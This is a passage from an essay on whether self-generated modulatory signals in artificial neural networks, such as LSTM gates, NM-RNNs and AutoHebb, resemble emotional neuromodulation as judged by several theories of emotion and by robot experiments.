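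The argument therefore supports only the claim that a self-generated signal resembles emotional modulation more than a schedule does in where it arises and how it responds to events. The signal isn't clearly more similar in scope, and the features it shares with emotion also belong to states that aren't emotional.

### Ordinary gates

Self-generated signals are common in artificial networks, and most have nothing to do with neuromodulation. An LSTM, for example, computes its gate values at every step from its input and recent activity, and nobody describes those values as emotional. In the smaller word-prediction networks of *Backpropamine*, each layer had about 200 cells with three gates each, so for every word it computed about 600 gate values and a single neuromodulatory signal, M.

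A defender could say that gates and neuromodulators do different jobs. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues, in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024), make that hard to maintain. Their neuromodulated recurrent network, or NM-RNN, has a small network that produces modulatory signals and a larger one that produces the answers. The larger network's recurrent weights are the sum of a few components, each of which picks up one pattern of activity and feeds another back into the network. The small network scales each component separately:

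weights in use = s₁ × component 1 + s₂ × component 2 + ...

Each s lies between 0 and 1 and can change from moment to moment. The trained components stay the same, so this is gain modulation (a change in how strongly connections act) rather than plasticity. Tsuda and colleagues also scaled connections, but they chose the factors and the neurons by hand, whereas training determines both in the NM-RNN.

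To see how scaling can act as a gate, Costacurta and colleagues simplified the larger network. They removed its inputs and nonlinear responses and chose components that don't interfere with one another. If s is constant, the activity in one component then fades as follows:

activity after time t = starting activity × e^(−(1 − s) × t / τ)

The constant τ (tau) sets how slowly the network changes. Suppose τ is 10 and the activity starts at 1. After 10 units of time, it has fallen to 0.37 if s is 0 and to 0.90 if s is 0.9. If s is 1, it is still 1, so the network has kept the memory intact. With inputs put back, τ at 1 and time divided into steps, the rule becomes:

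new activity = s × old activity + input

An LSTM updates each memory cell in much the same way:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

Here s acts as the forget gate. Costacurta and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the behaviour of an NM-RNN.

NM-RNNs also performed similarly to LSTMs on a task in which the network received a position in a list, then 25 integers, and had to give the integer at that position. Both learned to do this, while ordinary recurrent networks with as many parameters mostly failed. In the NM-RNN the researchers analysed, some of the signals switched between 0 and 1 at about the time the requested integer arrived. For this task, they had also let the larger network's activity feed back into the small one, as activity does in an LSTM.

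Producing its own modulation can't be enough to make a network emotional, because then a network that looks up a number in a list would be emotional too. We can still claim that a self-generated signal is closer to emotion than a schedule is, but only if we accept that an LSTM's gates are closer as well.

### Scope and reward

A natural reply is that an emotional signal must also reach a large part of the network and depend on reward. An LSTM gate acts on only a single cell, and the gates in a word predictor don't depend on reward. Both conditions have some basis in the brain, where neuromodulators spread widely and dopamine cells respond to reward.

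The condition that the signal reach the whole network fits badly with what makes these networks work. Miconi and colleagues got worse results with one modulatory neuron for the whole network than with one per layer. In *AutoHebb*, a network with two signals handled two tasks in one episode while a network with one signal mostly failed, although the two-signal network also had more plastic weights, which may explain the difference. Velez and Clune prevented forgetting with two chemical sources that never reached the same node.

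The modulatory signals in the NM-RNN also have different roles. In a timing task, the network received three cues and, after the third, had to produce a steadily rising output that lasted as long as the gap between the first two. Costacurta and colleagues trained it on four intervals and tested it on longer and shorter ones. With three modulatory signals, it did better on the new intervals than ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs with the same number of parameters. One signal separated short intervals from long ones before the third cue, and another seemed to help end the output. Performance got worse when the researchers held any one of the three signals near its starting value.

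This shows that the trained network relied on separate signals, but not that it needed them, because Costacurta and colleagues did not train a version in which all three components shared one. Even so, a strict condition on scope oddly implies that an engineer who improved a network by giving each layer its own signal would make it less emotional, for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion.

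A defender of the view that the signal is emotional can point out that brains also have several neuromodulators, so having more than one signal is no objection as long as each reaches widely, like the hunger and thirst modulators of Parussel and Smith. But signals in the brain also vary in how widely they reach. Some dopamine cells respond mainly to threats and send their fibres to only one part of the striatum, so there is no obvious point at which a signal becomes too local to count.

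Requiring reward does narrow the class. It excludes the word-prediction networks and the NM-RNN, whose tasks had no rewards, and ANML, whose gating network received only an image. However, it separates systems that work in the same way, since the word-prediction networks and the cue-task networks use the same equation for M. Some signals in networks trained with reward also barely respond to it, such as the signal in Miconi and Kay's ranking networks when the reward arrives.

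Requiring both conditions still doesn't exclude gates. An engineer could train an LSTM on the cue task, give it the last reward as an input and make all its cells share one forget gate. The network generates this gate itself, the gate reaches the whole layer, and training can make it depend on reward. It changes what the network remembers rather than how its weights change, but that doesn't disqualify it, because emotional modulation covers attention and action as well as learning. A defender of the resemblance to emotion has to add another condition or accept that the shared gate is a little like emotional modulation too. Accepting this is consistent, but it makes the resemblance modest.

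### The role of the outer loop

Another objection is that a self-generated signal isn't really the network's own, because gradient descent set the weights that produce M to reduce an error that an engineer had defined. On this view, the trained neuron is a more elaborate way for the engineer to set the learning rate, and the only important difference from a schedule is that the instructions are conditional.

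The usual reply is that evolution designed human emotions, so if design by an earlier process disqualified a signal from being emotional, it would disqualify them too. Nobody chooses to have a fast heartbeat when a dog lunges, but we still attribute the fear to the person, not to natural selection.

Adolphs and Andler offer a stronger version of this reply. They treat emotions as functional states, identified by their causes and effects rather than the material they occur in. They argue that we need to know a state's history to know what it is for, whether that history is evolution, learning or human engineering. They compare this to sunburn. A chemical burn could leave the skin in an identical condition, but it wouldn't be sunburn because the sun didn't cause it. They even hold that an exact copy of a person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would have no emotions because its states would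 have no history to give them a function.

On their account, the outer loop supports calling the signal emotional because it gives M a function, which M would lack in an identical network that got its weights by chance. They say explicitly that robots could in principle have emotions, and that engineering, instead of evolution, would explain those emotions.

But by the same reasoning, M's function is narrow. Natural selection shaped fear over many generations in which animals had to eat, mate, avoid predators and care for their young, often at the same time, whereas gradient descent shaped M to raise one score on one kind of task. Learning and culture also change what people fear during their lives, while in the cue task the weights leading into the modulatory neuron stayed fixed throughout each episode, so only changes in the rest of the network could alter what it responded to.

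The objection also leaves the difference between a signal and a schedule in place. Gradient descent can tune a schedule just as it tunes M, but the schedule does the same thing whether or not the reward changes.

### Appraisal and motivational theories

None of these arguments depends on a particular theory of emotion, and the theories disagree about what a network would need.

Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion starts when someone judges that an event helps or threatens something they care about. The psychologist Nico Frijda built an early computer model based on this idea and proposed four functions that emotions should have in a robot. Cañamero used these functions in a simulated world where agents had to find resources and avoid enemies. AutoHebb's signal performs some of the functions better than others.

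| Frijda's function | AutoHebb's signal |
|---|---|
| Show that an event is relevant to the agent's concerns | In part, since it depends on whether the answer was right |
| Detect difficulties in satisfying those concerns | In part, since wrong answers can make it larger |
| Set goals, change priorities and move resources | No, it only changes plastic weights |
| Do all this for every concern at the same time | No, the only concern is answering correctly |

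Cañamero says a system with mechanisms for some of these functions can be said to have emotions in part, from a functional point of view. By that standard, AutoHebb has a small part of an emotion. The standard is generous, because the error signal in ordinary gradient descent also registers wrong answers. Fellous, who sees emotions as patterns of neuromodulation, would object to the approach itself, since he thinks emotions in robots should not simply result from cognitive evaluation.

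Like motivational theorists, Frijda gave action a central place. In his account, each emotion changes the relation between an agent and its surroundings in its own way. Anger blocks outside influences, fear protects against them, and sadness delays action when the agent isn't ready for it. The signal M has no comparable effect. After a mistake, it can make a network less likely to repeat the same answer, but it doesn't make the network more cautious in general or prepare it to flee.

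An experiment with two Lego robots comes closer to what a motivational theorist would look for. The robots shared an arena with two resources, and each robot needed both to survive. They could not recognize each other, and they often "died" because one blocked a resource or because they stopped for something they didn't urgently need. Orlando Avila-García and Cañamero added a simulated hormone that depended on how badly the robot needed a resource and how close it was to death. When a robot's need was high but death was not near, the hormone made it ignore its bump sensors, so it pushed the other robot aside. When death was near, the sensors worked normally and the robot backed away, while the resource it didn't need became less noticeable.

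The robots survived much better with the hormone. Their behaviour resembled fighting and fleeing, although the researchers had programmed neither and had changed only what the robots perceived. But the hormone sometimes made a robot in a corner keep pushing against the wall until it "died". The hormone changed how the robots responded to the world immediately, without any learning, whereas M can change behaviour only by first changing weights.

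### Bodily and constructionist theories

Bodily theorists hold that feelings come from how the brain registers changes in the body. *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (LeDoux and Brown, 2017) describes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's version of this view. In his account, circuits deep in the brain first trigger behaviour and bodily reactions without any awareness, and feelings arise when other areas register those reactions. Damasio originally placed these areas in the cortex but later attributed basic feelings to regions below it.

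A plastic network has nothing equivalent to the body in this account. Reward is an input from outside, and M doesn't change a heartbeat or a temperature that the network could detect. The nearest equivalents are again in robots. Avila-García and Cañamero built a "prey" robot that could suffer damage and a "predator" that could inflict it. A hormone rose when the predator came near and then faded slowly. The hormone made the prey register damage before any occurred, so the prey moved away earlier and survived more often. Cañamero regards this as a simple model of anxiety as anticipation of harm.

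LeDoux and Brown doubt that the body plays so large a role in emotion. They cite patients whose nervous systems no longer regulate the body properly and who mainly report weaker feelings, not an absence of feeling. If they are right, lacking a body would make a network less like an emotional animal, but it might not settle whether the network's signal is emotional.

Constructionists deny that there is a special emotional mechanism. Adolphs and Andler read Lisa Feldman Barrett as holding that brains build each emotion flexibly from more general processes, such as attention, evaluation and motivation, and that the result varies greatly between people and occasions. They disagree with her about this variability. For a constructionist, M could be one ingredient of an emotion, but so could an LSTM gate. Neither would be emotional on its own, because emotion depends on what the whole system builds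 from its ingredients.

Adolphs and Andler reject that theory, but they also think it is a mistake to look for emotion in one part. They regard emotions as states of an entire organism and argue that not even the amygdala could implement one on its own. They also expect many different events to lead to the same emotional state, and that state to lead to many kinds of behaviour. AutoHebb meets the first expectation in a simple way, because errors on any pair can produce a similar signal. It does not meet the second, because the signal can only change plastic weights.

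### LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory

LeDoux and Brown use a much stricter standard for emotion because they define fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger. They call the amygdala-centred circuits that detect threats and produce defensive reactions "defensive survival circuits", and hold that activity in these circuits is not fear.

They explain the difference by following what happens when someone sees a snake:

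1. The visual cortex represents the snake, and memory adds the fact that snakes can be dangerous. The person isn't yet aware of any of this.
2. Networks in the cortex form a further representation of that information, and the person becomes aware that there is a dangerous snake.
3. Memories about the person's own self enter the representation, so the awareness becomes one of a snake that may harm *me*.
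4. Meanwhile, the amygdala triggers bodily reactions and the release of neuromodulators, which alter processing throughout the brain, including the networks that form these representations.

Knowing that you are looking at a pencil also involves the self, but it isn't emotional because it lacks the reactions in the last step. Fear needs both those reactions and a representation of oneself. LeDoux and Brown sum up the need for self-representation as "no you, no emotion". The review *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* reports that LeDoux still held in 2021 that every emotional state involves this kind of self-awareness.

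In the theory, neuromodulators are thus only one of several inputs to the process that produces a feeling, along with bodily feedback and direct connections from the amygdala. M would at most correspond to one such input, in a system that lacks the process itself. AutoHebb's control network takes another network's activity as input, which might look like a higher-order representation, but it uses that activity only to compute a number and doesn't represent the other network as something that could come to harm.

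Four findings support the separation between defensive circuits and felt fear. Feelings of fear correlate poorly with bodily and behavioural reactions. Threatening pictures can activate the amygdala in people who don't consciously see them and report no fear. The same happens in patients with "blindsight" when a threat appears in the part of their visual field that they cannot consciously see. Damage to the amygdala interferes with bodily reactions to threats but does not remove the feeling of fear.

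Most of this evidence relies on what people say they feel. It shows that defensive reactions can occur without reported fear, but a critic can argue that people have some feelings they can't report. LeDoux and Brown find the idea of inaccessible feelings unconvincing and hard to test. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that LeDoux and Brown "go too far" in requiring higher-order thought, and cites decades of work by Jaak Panksepp on similarities between the emotional circuits of all mammals. In Panksepp's view, the basic feelings come first and the cortex elaborates them. That would make it easier to attribute feelings to animals, but not much easier to attribute them to artificial networks, because Panksepp tied those feelings to particular brain circuits.

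Higher-order theory has other critics. The review *The hatching of consciousness* notes that LeDoux doesn't engage with long-standing objections to the theory. A reviewer of his later book, *The Four Realms of Existence*, asks why representing one's own mental contents should produce consciousness and not just another form of thinking about thinking. The question matters for machines because an engineer could feed M back into a network as an input and add a record of the network's own past successes and failures. This might be a start if a feeling requires only that a system represent its own states. If a feeling requires something more, it isn't yet clear from the theory what an engineer would have to build.

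Part of the disagreement is about what "emotion" means. Adolphs and Andler set conscious feelings aside so that they can study what emotions do in animals, infants and perhaps robots. LeDoux and Brown use the word only for conscious feelings, though LeDoux had earlier written of "unconscious emotional functions" in humans and other animals, a phrase that fits Adolphs and Andler's usage better. The two pairs could agree on everything a robot did and how it worked, and still disagree about whether to call its state fear.

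### Conditions for emotion in robots

In an earlier essay, which Cañamero quotes, Ralph Adolphs set out conditions for saying that a robot has emotions. He argued that we need a theory of what emotions are, and that the robot must be situated in the world and have an internal organization like ours in the relevant respects. Behaving as if it were afraid is not enough. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions*, similarly distinguish emotional expression, which helps a robot communicate, from emotion as a way of organizing its behaviour.

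M easily meets the requirement that an emotion do more than fool an observer, since it affects learning and nobody designed it to look emotional. The requirement that the system be situated in a world is harder to meet. The maze networks act in a simulated environment and are affected by the results, but a word predictor never affects the text it reads. Neither kind of network has an internal organization much like an animal's.

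Cañamero tries to meet these conditions by giving robots a simulated physiology. Each robot has internal quantities, such as energy and hydration, that must stay within a safe range for it to keep working. Simulated hormones respond to those quantities, alter what the robot notices or does, and fade at their own speed. A signal in such a robot can respond to what matters to it in a sense that doesn't depend on an engineer's score.

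One of these robots, a robot dog, had an "arousal" signal closely related to modulated plasticity. Its arousal rose when it encountered novelty while exploring unfamiliar objects. The arousal fell quickly if a person stroked the robot or showed their face, and more slowly if it was left alone. Cañamero notes that such a signal can also set the learning rate of a neural network. Unlike AutoHebb's signal, the robot's arousal outlasts the event that caused it and gives the robot a reason to seek help.

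A signal set from outside can sometimes work better than one a robot generates itself. In another experiment, a humanoid robot built to have something like emotions had to find "food" and "water". Its "pleasure" hormone, which made resources more attractive, rose as the robot satisfied its needs. Other runs used fixed amounts of the hormone for comparison. In some environments, a constant moderate level kept the robot in better condition than the level that responded to its needs. Whether a signal resembles emotion is therefore a separate question from whether it improves performance.

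### Six points of comparison

Between them, the theories include four features that the simple argument for closeness leaves out. To have valence, a signal or its effects must differ reliably between good and bad events. Persistence means the modulatory state outlasts the event that caused it because of its own dynamics, as the robot dog's arousal did. A permanent weight change isn't enough, because a fact learned calmly also lasts. Breadth of effect is the number of kinds of processing that the signal alters directly. The fourth feature is self-representation, which LeDoux and Brown require for a felt emotion.

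A system can have one feature of emotion and lack another. Velez and Clune's diffusion network has the clearest valence, but it doesn't compute its own signal. Backpropamine networks do, but two that perform equally well can give the signal opposite signs. The numbers in *Mood Swings* last longest within an episode, but only because nothing that happens to the agent can change them.

| System | Origin | Scope | Valence | Persistence | Breadth of effect | Self-representation |
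|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Engineer, in advance | Usually the whole network | None | None, since events don't affect it | Speed of learning | None |
| *Mood Swings* | Experimenters | All of the agent's learning | The equations separate reward from danger, but the mood numbers don't react to either | Constant through an episode, whatever happens | Learning, and through it later risk-taking | None |
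| Diffusion network | Feedback released at two hand-placed points | Nodes within 1.5 units of a source | Positive after food, negative after poison | None, since the chemical disappears at once | Weight changes | None |
| Backpropamine | A neuron in the network | One plastic layer | No fixed meaning for the sign | Possible through recurrent activity, but not established | Weight changes | None built in |
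| AutoHebb | A control network that reads the main network | All plastic connections, or one of two sets of plastic weights | Negative after errors in the simplest ranking network, with no response to success | None of its own, only through changed weights | Weight changes | None, though one part reads another's activity |
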